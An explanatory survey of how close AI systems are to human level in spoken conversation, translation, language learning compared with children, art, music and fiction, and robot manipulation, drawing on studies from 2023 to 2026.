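In 2025, machines were still well behind people at spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played short recorded conversations to 397 people and asked them whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and the real English speakers 87% of the time. The systems came close to the human level at remembering what the other speaker had said and replying sensibly. Their rhythm, stress, flat emotion and lack of "um"s and breaths gave them away, which looks more like an engineering problem than a failure to understand language. Li and colleagues also made the task easier for the machines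 by leaving out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems could not yet do that.

### Translation and the languages with little text

Professional raters already prefer machine translation to human translation in many cases. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest that used deliberately difficult documents. The human translations were in the top-scoring group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs. For the other 9, at least one system clearly outscored the human translator.

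Bilingual people can still find sentences that leading models mistranslate. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with the usual word, which means female nurses, although the nurses must be men to hold a men's record. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42% of the examples in the main test set.

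That figure is a poor guide to ordinary translation, because contributors could submit an example only if nearly all the models they tried it on had failed. The faults were also easy to overlook. When bilingual raters compared translations without knowing what to look for, they gave the human versions 81 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After reading what each example was testing, they gave the human versions 91 and Gemini's 68.

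Zouhar and colleagues then showed the models the same notes before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some notes practically gave away the answer, but most of the failures evidently occurred because the models missed the difficulty, not because they couldn't write the right sentence. When the models wrote their own notes about possible difficulties before translating, the pass rate reached only 13%. A careful human translator notices such difficulties unprompted, and it isn't clear whether more training will get models to do the same or whether that needs a new method.

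The more basic problem for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages is that they have hardly any digital text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that can translate from 1,600 languages to some degree, and into about 1,200. The paper estimates that the system raises the number of languages that models understand well enough from about 200 to more than 400. Earlier models could often get the gist of a rarely written language but could not produce it. Producing a language is harder because a writer has to know words that a reader could guess from context.

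Meta's specialised models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, translated these languages as well as a general model with 70 billion, or better. The team achieved this by gathering text, paying people to write more, and generating artificial examples. For some languages, however, much of the available text is the Bible, which doesn't help much with translating everyday conversation.

### What linguists wanted to explain

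Children learn these languages easily, whether or not anyone writes them down. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children can do this only because they are born with a "universal grammar", which limits the kinds of language they will consider.

To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the "is" that belongs to the main clause, giving "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" To do this, they have to treat "the dog that is barking" as a unit, whatever its length. The simplest rule would be to move the first "is", but that gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children very rarely make this mistake, although they hear few sentences that would teach them to avoid it. Chomsky concluded that they never consider rules based on counting words. He calls a language with such rules impossible, meaning that no child could learn it in the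 normal way.

In March 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues attacked ChatGPT in the *New York Times*. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) quotes their charge that such programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If that were true, a model's success with English wouldn't help explain why human languages have the structure they do, because the model would have learned an impossible language just as easily.

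The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi replied the same year that language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they produce complicated grammatical sentences, including new ones, without a built-in universal grammar. He also argued that they are serious scientific theories of language, since they make exact predictions about any sentence. Linguists' earlier theories of grammar could not generate a page of decent English.

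*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) answers that models need vastly more data than children, so they don't explain how children learn language from so little. It compares models to aeroplanes, which fly without explaining how birds do. This is a good reply to the claim that models explain how children learn. Piantadosi's narrower point still holds, because models have shown that a learner can acquire most of a language's grammar from text without starting with that grammar. Before these models existed, many linguists doubted that any amount of text would be enough.

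### Training models on impossible languages

Researchers can test the "equal facility" charge directly by inventing impossible languages and training models on them. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) did this with small versions of GPT-2 in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered English text in various ways, trained a separate model on each version, and compared how quickly the models learned to predict their text.

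One of the invented languages has a counting rule. A marker, S for singular or P for plural, comes four words after the verb it belongs to, so "She folds the big blue towels carefully" becomes "She fold the big blue towels S carefully". In the comparison language, the marker comes straight after the verb, as in "She fold S the big blue towels carefully". The models could learn the counting rule, but they learned the comparison language more efficiently and assigned lower probabilities to violations of its rule than to violations of the counting rule. They had the most difficulty with text whose words were in random order.

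So the facility was not equal. But a model would have trouble with random word order whatever kind of learner it was, because there is less to predict from. A rule that scrambles sentences in a reversible way is different, as reading backwards shows. The probability of the sentence "dogs bark" can be worked out from either end:

P(dogs) × P(bark, given dogs) = P(bark) × P(dogs, given bark)

The same holds for a whole book, so a perfect model would predict English exactly as well backwards as forwards. Any difference in a real model comes from the way it learns, and linguists would like to know whether that resembles the way people learn.

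The evidence so far suggests that a language model's learning doesn't closely resemble a child's. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* reviews the experiments and argues that models often learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that the ones they find difficult are just more complex or more random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to other languages. It found that models learned each real language about as easily as its impossible variants, and often did better on the variants. A learner with human limits should have shown a clear difference in difficulty between real and impossible languages.

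The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the counting experiment by Kallini's team did not compare the counting rule with a rule based on phrases. In the team's comparison language, the marker always sits next to its verb, so the models may have done better on that language because the distance was shorter. A fairer comparison would put the marker after the verb's whole object, whether that was "it" or "the big blue towels".

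*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that the ranking of invented languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary. It also argues that models' ability to learn impossible patterns is trivial, since people can learn them too. In 2003 a team that included the linguist Andrea Moro taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules based on word position. The volunteers learned both kinds, but a brain region associated with grammar became more active only as they mastered the real rules. This supports Chomsky's idea that people treat the two kinds differently, though the volunteers were adults learning a few rules, and it would be unethical to test the idea by raising a child in an impossible language.

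Chomsky's original charge was too strong, because models do learn some impossible languages more slowly. The weaker charge, that models don't share people's particular limits, has held up better. Neither charge has much bearing on whether a machine can use English. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) remarks that engineers designed language models to learn real languages, so it is unsurprising if the models are biased towards them. That fits Guerzhoy's argument that every successful learner has built-in assumptions that suit what it learns.

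In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that models can show linguists what is learnable from text and which explanations of grammar are unnecessary, but cannot replace linguistic theory. In a 2026 reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, they reject the view that a system which learns from strings of words can pick up only shallow statistics, and the assumption that the models of 2026 are as informative as models will get.

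*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on their article, says it is unscientific to judge models by their agreement with one theory of grammar. It also notes that models trained only to predict text are poor at conversation. The public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, whose developers had trained a similar model further on examples and ratings from people. To converse usefully, a model therefore needed a second kind of training as well as a great deal of text.

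### Counting a child's words

Home recordings suggest that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, depending on the family. At 5 million a year, a child would have heard about 50 million words by age ten.

Llama 3.1, which did about as well as the human participants in Jones and Bergen's experiment, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion. The leading American companies no longer publish their figures. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the comparison is roughly:

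| Learner | Words | Multiple of a ten-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| Child of ten | 50 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 4,500 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 12 trillion | 230,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 540,000 |

A child would need over five million years to hear as many words as Qwen3 trained on. But Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages, along with law, chemistry and programming, so a model would need far less text to learn one language.

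The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is meant to measure how much text a machine needs to learn language. Entrants in the two main tracks train models on fewer than 100 million or fewer than 10 million words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. A child who heard 5 million words a year would take 20 years to hear 100 million. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text used in the competition's first year resembled what children encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia.

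One of the tests consists of pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The 2023 winner, from the University of Oslo, got about 85% right after training on 100 million words. Llama 2 got about 84% after training on around 2 trillion tokens, and individual people get about 89%. This suggests that a model can learn most of the grammar such tests cover without an enormous amount of text.

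These models do much worse on meaning than on grammar, and would struggle to hold a conversation with a ten-year-old. The Oslo group won again in 2024 with a model that scored 86% on grammar but only 58% on a test of everyday knowledge. The test is to pick which of two descriptions makes more sense, so guessing would score 50%.

The winning models also went through the same text many times, which no child does. In 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more computation generally did better, although the best also changed the data, the design or the training target. They limited the computation in 2025, and new designs and training targets again produced the best results. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether the successful methods work beyond English.

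### Do sight and evolution close the gap?

Counting only words may understate how much data a child receives, because children also see, touch and move. LeCun has compared the totals in bytes. If each of the two million nerve fibres from the eyes carries about one byte a second, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day receives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of ten. At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, the child has received about twice as much data as the model.

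Some of what a child sees clearly helps with learning language. In 2024 researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one small child's head, along with what people said to him. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But children born blind also become fluent, usually with at most a modest delay, so visual input can't be what makes language learnable. In BabyLM's 2024 track for models that learn from both pictures and text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

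The other candidate is evolution, which gives a baby's brain a head start over a random network. But the human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. Qwen3's training text is almost 200,000 times as large. Whatever evolution gave children must therefore be compact, such as a way of wiring the brain and a rule for learning. This supports the view that an idea is missing, because it implies that a short recipe for learning language from little data exists and that engineers don't have it.

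Supporters of scaling can answer that a trained model may also learn a new language from very little data. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit of such books came from the example sentences rather than the grammatical explanations. The person in the comparison was an adult who already knew other languages, so the result is more relevant to learning a second language than a first.

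### What a solution would look like

If the goal is a machine that uses language, typed conversation is close enough to solved that the remaining tests should cover speech, translation and smaller languages. A good speech test would require that practised interrogators could not pick out the machine in an hour-long phone call with interruptions. In translation, a model would have to correctly translate nearly all the examples people collect after its release, without being given notes about what to watch for. For a smaller language such as Maasai, speakers would have to judge the results as good as a bilingual neighbour's. Models could plausibly pass all these tests with more recordings and more work.

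Learning as a child does is a much stricter target. A team would train a model on no more than 50 million words of the sort children hear, and could add sound, video or live conversation. The model would have to match ten-year-olds at following a new story, carrying out instructions and explaining what somebody meant. The same method should work for several unrelated languages. Help from a larger language model, which one BabyLM track allows, would not count, because the smaller model would benefit indirectly from the trillions of words used to train the larger one. Such a method would also be useful for languages like Kalamang, for which nobody will ever collect trillions of words.

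For linguists in Chomsky's tradition, a solution would be a theory that predicts which invented rules people will find natural and which mistakes children will make. A network that learned from 50 million words would be well worth studying, but if nobody could say how it learned, linguists would have to explain the network as well as the child.

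## Art: who judges, and by what test?

Paintings, songs and bedtime stories can't be marked against an answer key as a grammar test can. The same machine can therefore reach "human level" in art by one standard and fall short by another. The standard could be that people can't tell its art from a person's, that they like it as much, that it is as original, or that they value it as highly once they know a machine made it.

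If machines fall short in the art they can produce, the question is still whether fixing that requires a new idea or more of what already works. But if people simply prefer art made by people, there may be no technical problem to solve.

### How a picture comes out of noise

Many picture generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, a program takes a captioned photograph and mixes in random speckle, like the picture on an untuned television:

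noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The photograph is untouched when a is 1 and entirely replaced by noise when a is 0. At a = 0.01, the photograph has a tenth of its original strength and the noise is almost at full strength. A network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The program added the noise itself, so it can measure the error in the prediction and adjust the network's parameters, as in training a language model to predict the next word. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a caption such as "a heron in a car park". The network predicts the noise and the program removes a little of it, often repeating these steps a few dozen times. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones add details such as feathers.

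Researchers published the idea behind diffusion models in 2015 and got it working well by 2020. Since then, developers have improved the results largely by scaling up a known method, with bigger networks, more captioned pictures and more compute. But training reduces the error in predicting noise, and a low error doesn't show that anyone would want a picture on their wall, so somebody has to ask people.

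### Telling and liking

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed his readers 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked them to tell which were which. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that about 11,000 people took part and that their median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The two most popular pictures were by AI, even among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art.

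Alexander excluded AI pictures with misshapen hands or garbled text, and human pictures with obvious giveaways. The test therefore shows what picture generators can do when a person selects their best results, which are much better than their average output. Many of the favourites were Impressionist, and only one of the Impressionist pictures was by a human. With the Impressionist pictures removed, human pictures took the top two places and AI pictures took four of the top ten.

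Professional artists scored 66%. One digital artist was bothered by an AI picture of a ruined gateway that Alexander especially liked, because its ornaments did not look like anything, or even like a worn-down version of anything. She said human artists who don't know what a detail should be leave it vague. Most people evidently don't look that closely, so the verdict depends on who is judging.

People also don't separate who made a picture from whether they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed Alexander's data and found that people judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time. People may enjoy a picture more if they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Either way, a machine's pictures can pass for human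 work partly because people like them.

Poetry shows the same pattern. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people a mixture of poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers correctly judged whether a person or ChatGPT had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher than the poets' work. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 230 of these readers and found that, for each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person had written it.

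One objection is that most people have bad taste. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz discusses the argument that AI pictures are mostly kitsch and that people like kitsch. If so, experts should judge the pictures differently.

### What expert readers preferred

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited writers trained at leading American writing programmes. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained ChatGPT further on the author's complete works and repeated the comparison.

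| Readers and question | Chose the AI passage before extra training | Chose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 28 expert readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| 28 expert readers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| 516 general readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

(The "before" figures are approximate, because they convert the study's odds ratios into percentages.)

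Greater scale did not cause this reversal. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author, and authors with more published work did not get noticeably better imitations. The training seems to have helped by removing habits that experts disliked, especially clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages written before the training and 3% of those written after it. This is good evidence that the flat style of AI prose was an engineering problem that could be solved cheaply.

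The study is weaker evidence about writing in general, because the researchers told the models what each passage should contain and the author being imitated had already supplied the voice. The human writers were also imitating someone, which may not show them at their best.

### Longer works

PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a similar test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence. Readers couldn't reliably tell AI stories of about 350 words from stories by established fantasy authors, and they preferred the AI ones. Lawrence (2025) expected human authors to clearly win with 20,000-word novellas, but he couldn't find enough readers to test this, or persuade busy authors to write them. In University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers behind the 450-word study also says that staying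 coherent over a whole book is the bigger challenge. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, so a limit on input length doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI stories of about 5,000 words. A language model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published stories, and five models wrote stories from those prompts. One of the five also answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. Even without the answers about style, a classifier could use the rest to separate human stories from AI ones with a score of about 93 out of 100. The AI stories tended to spell out their themes and follow one tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

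A tidy plot isn't necessarily a bad one. The human stories came from published writers, and most adults would struggle to write 5,000 words with well-handled flashbacks. The models probably met the standard of an ordinary adult some time ago, and these studies measure how far they are from professionals.

Some of that distance appears in readers' preferences. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human scripts adapted from novels with scripts by a model that had practised on twenty other novels. They preferred the human script in 47 of 75 judgments and the AI script in 21, most often criticising the AI's dialogue. Two of the five readers had co-written the paper, so this is only a hint. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) asked keen readers to compare human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They had trouble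 identifying the AI translation but still preferred the human one. In December, The Publisher's *Readers can’t spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reported that readers preferred human literary translations two times out of three.

Book sales are another measure. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), the South African writer Coral Hart says she has sold over a million copies of more than 370 books drafted with AI. She writes the characters and outlines herself, and a proofreader looks for signs of AI. But Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI sold less than the others.

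### Songs

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one from a user of the AI music service Suno and one from an independent artist. When listeners picked one song as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% for pairs that sounded alike. These figures exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "don't know". Listeners who had played an instrument for years did better.

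*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns that researchers can bias such tests by choosing the outputs themselves. Figueiredo and colleagues avoided this by using songs people had posted online, though people presumably post their better ones. In an earlier study that the team cites, listeners generally preferred AI songs to those of independent artists, but the researchers had hand-picked the AI songs.

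By July 2026, more than half of the new music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer was AI-generated, according to an announcement cited in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026). Listeners have shown much less interest. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, and that bots accounted for much of the listening.

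### A million bedtime stories

A million parents know many plots between them, even if each knows only three. If they all ask the same model for a story, their children may hear much the same one. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small OpenAI model wrote 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

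In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. For 79% of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

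Answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for measuring similarity, because any two answers to the same request share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even so, pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80% included a river.

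People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might repeat themselves too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. There is better evidence that people who use AI for ideas produce similar work. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but their stories were more alike than those of unaided writers.

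Learning to predict text should not by itself make a model repetitive. If 40% of the metaphors in its training data were rivers, a perfect predictor would produce rivers 40% of the time. But developers then train models to give answers that people approve of, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard form of this training, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

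original probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's approval score and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose "river" and "thief" start out equally likely, β is 0.1, and "river" scores just 0.2 higher. Since e² is about 7.4, the model will now choose "river" 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters has turned into a near monopoly.

Experiments support this explanation. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that training a model for approval made its output much less varied than training it to imitate examples did. Training for approval doesn't fully explain why different companies' models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text that other models wrote, but say the causes remain unclear.

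Better instructions reduce the sameness somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Further training on one author's books also got rid of clichés, so at least some of the sameness comes from how companies train their models and can be removed.

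Inventing a new style is a much harder test of originality. Researchers could train a picture generator only on art made before 1900 and see whether any prompt led it to produce something like Cubism, though an ordinary adult would fail that test too.

### Does art need a maker?

In *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read either a human story or one by ChatGPT. They found the AI story better and more absorbing, but rated stories higher when told a person had written them. Many experiments with paintings have found a similar penalty for AI labels. However, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect in short fiction. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72 and those labelled as AI 4.52, a difference too small to detect reliably with about 250 readers.

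When readers rate the same story lower because it is labelled as a machine's work, they are responding to something besides the words, so the lower rating can't show that the machine wrote badly. Leo Tolstoy argued in 1897 that art passes on a feeling the artist has actually had. By that definition, a diffusion model can't make art, however good its images are. The writer Ted Chiang argued in 2024 that art comes from making many choices, and that someone who types a short prompt makes very few. *Dream machine* holds that audiences find meaning only in work with a human source they can know about.

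The usual reply is that these arguments concern the value of a work, not a machine's ability to produce it. A child may prefer a parent's story to a better one from a machine because it is the parent's, and no improvement in the machine would change that. This reply seems right about such cases, but it depends on blind judges noticing everything that matters. Sumner recalls in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art* that Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fooled the experts of his day, although even an amateur can now see that they are inferior. People may likewise learn to see faults in AI art that they now miss.

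If a maker's lack of lived experience causes mistakes in the work, the argument about experience becomes one about ability. Incoherent ornaments and weak dialogue could be such mistakes. If they are, careful readers should keep finding them in unlabelled work, however much developers train their models. The expert readers' verdict on 450-word passages counts against this, but a short passage gives a writer little chance to go wrong. Lawrence's novella experiment would be a much better test, but it may be hard to find enough readers willing to finish eight novellas.

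## Robotics: is more data enough, or are touch and hands missing?

In 2025 robots completed nearly all of Holson's fifteen household jobs, and Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. A year later, there is still no robot that can reliably finish a basket of laundry.

Robotics could still be hard because robots have too little data to learn from. Their hands may also be too clumsy and have too little sense of touch, which would be a hardware problem that training couldn't fix. Or nobody may yet have had the idea that would let a machine learn to handle things as people do. Companies have mostly bet on data, and since late 2025 a few have collected enough to show how much it helps.

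### From a photograph to a movement

Many of the leading companies control their robots with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. These are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google engineers built the first vision-language-action model, RT-2, in 2023. They took a language model that could also process images and trained it to steer a robot arm.

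RT-2 received a photograph from the robot's camera and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. It output a string of numbers like 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217. The first number determined whether the robot carried on. The next three set the gripper's position, the three after that its angle, and the last how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model produced another string. Moving one can might take dozens of rounds.

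Each movement was a short sequence of whole numbers, so the model could learn to predict movements the same way it had learned to predict words. The model also kept some of its knowledge from the web. The Google team put the can on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and the robot took it to Swift's picture, although she had never appeared in the robot recordings.

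Newer models often produce a series of movements at once. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that joins a vision-language model to a smaller network, which works much like a diffusion picture generator. In training, a program mixes a recorded movement with random noise:

noisy movement = τ × recorded movement + (1 − τ) × noise

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network learns to predict the change that leads from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, the program starts with pure noise and takes five steps in the predicted direction, each a fifth of the way. Suppose the gripper should move forward 10 millimetres and the noise happens to be −5. The difference is 15, so each step adds 3 if the predictions are perfect, and the value goes from −5 to −2, 1, 4, 7 and finally 10.

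Both kinds of model learn mainly by copying, so they need recordings that pair a camera's view with the movement that followed. Very few such recordings existed before roboticists began to make them.

### Why people have to collect the data

For RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, people steered the robots by remote control through more than 130,000 short tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting something in it.

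Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Teach and Grow* why robotics can't avoid this expense. Books and web pages already existed, but a record of a movement and its physical result doesn't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Physical conditions also multiply. Ten cup shapes, ten positions, ten kinds of light and ten kinds of clutter already make 10,000 combinations to cover.

Ken Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year shortage comes from a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, which compared robot recordings with the text that language models learn from, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read. As a rough check, reading Llama 3.1's 12 trillion words at 240 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 95,000 years. Goldberg thought conventional engineering should fill the gap at first, so that robots can do useful work and collect data while they earn money, as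 Waymo's cars do.

Companies have since found a cheaper way to collect data. A worker does a job using a pair of handheld grippers like a robot's, while cameras and other sensors record the movements. This doesn't require a robot, and people work faster and more fluently than when they control one remotely. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 announcement by an American robotics company, reported 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours being added each week. By April 2026 Generalist had over half a million hours. Xiaomi has more than 100,000 hours, and a language model wrote descriptions of all of them in about two weeks.

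Public data is far scarcer. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 public collections and got only 6,692 hours of recordings that included the robot's movements.

| Collection | Hours | Equivalent in years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| 23 public collections | 6,692 | 0.8 |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
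| Goldberg's target | 877 million | 100,000 |

At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need nearly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's target. If it doubled its pace every year, it would need about eleven.

Robots may not need that much data. Language models learned law and chemistry as well as English from their text, and nobody expects a laundry robot to know so many different things. A ten-year-old can fold a shirt after about 44,000 waking hours, assuming twelve a day. By April, Generalist had more than eleven times as many hours of recordings. Either its recordings lack something that a child's experience includes, such as touch, or its models learn less from each hour than a child does.

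### How much the extra data helps

Xiaomi ran the clearest experiment on this question. Its engineers trained copies of one model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings, then gave each copy the same further training on robots. They tested the robots on putting away shoes, packing bags, and tidying tables and sofas. The training had covered these jobs, but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

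The robots succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper recordings, 53% with an eighth of them, and 75% with all of them. The last doubling of the recordings, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added six percentage points. Success also rose with model size, from 61% with about 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with twice as many and 79% with four times as many.

This is good evidence that a lack of data was holding the robots back, but it also suggests that data alone would be a very slow way to make them reliable. The last doubling cut failures from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling did the same, reaching 99% success would take about 15 more, or roughly 640 million hours (73,000 years) of recordings. That is close to Goldberg's figure, probably by coincidence, since two measurements can't support such a long forecast. Even the six-point gain may be partly luck, because the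 percentages for single jobs look like the results of about a dozen attempts each.

Generalist reached 99% by letting its robots practise each job. For GEN-1, the model it released in April 2026, about an hour of robot data per job was enough. The table compares GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 without the earlier training on people's movements.

| Job | GEN-0 without earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
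|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% shows the value of the recordings, because only the earlier training differed. The rise from 64% to 99% has several causes. GEN-1 had more data and compute than GEN-0, but Generalist also changed how it trained the model, let the robots learn from their own attempts, and improved the software that ran them.

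Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, including 86 T-shirts, 200 boxes and more than 1,800 packs of blocks. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would complete 200 boxes in a row in about one run in seven, so a company that can choose which run to publish could show one without exceeding 99%. The blocks are more impressive, because a robot with that success rate would almost never complete 1,800 in a row. Generalist says not every job it tried reached 99%, and some jobs would need higher rates to be useful.

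These results are compatible with Xiaomi's. A robot can be very good at a job it has practised and still fail a quarter of the time in a room it has never seen. Being good at practised jobs is often enough in a factory, but a household robot also has to work in unfamiliar rooms.

### Learning from a single demonstration

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot model that could sometimes do a new job after one demonstration, without any practice. The model can take in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. Engineers added a 3- to 12-second recording of somebody doing the job to this input, without changing the model's parameters. Across ten short jobs, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. Ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised this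 to 83%. Earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of training steps.

Generalist did not train the model to learn from single examples, and the ability appeared only after months of training on ordinary recordings. GPT-3 surprised researchers in a similar way in 2020. Generalist's result counts against the claim that learning quickly from a demonstration requires an entirely different kind of system.

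The result doesn't show that the robot can learn new things the way a person would. The ten jobs were short and simple, and the engineers did not check whether the earlier recordings contained anything like them. Those recordings cover so many hours in homes and warehouses that they very likely include someone opening a jar. Generalist itself compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

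The robots' improvisations are better evidence of generalisation. After five minutes of demonstrations in which somebody brushed a block into a bowl, a robot given a banana used it as a brush. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it in. The engineers searched nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes for the closest matches and found little that resembled either behaviour. However, they published these as examples and did not report how often the robot succeeded.

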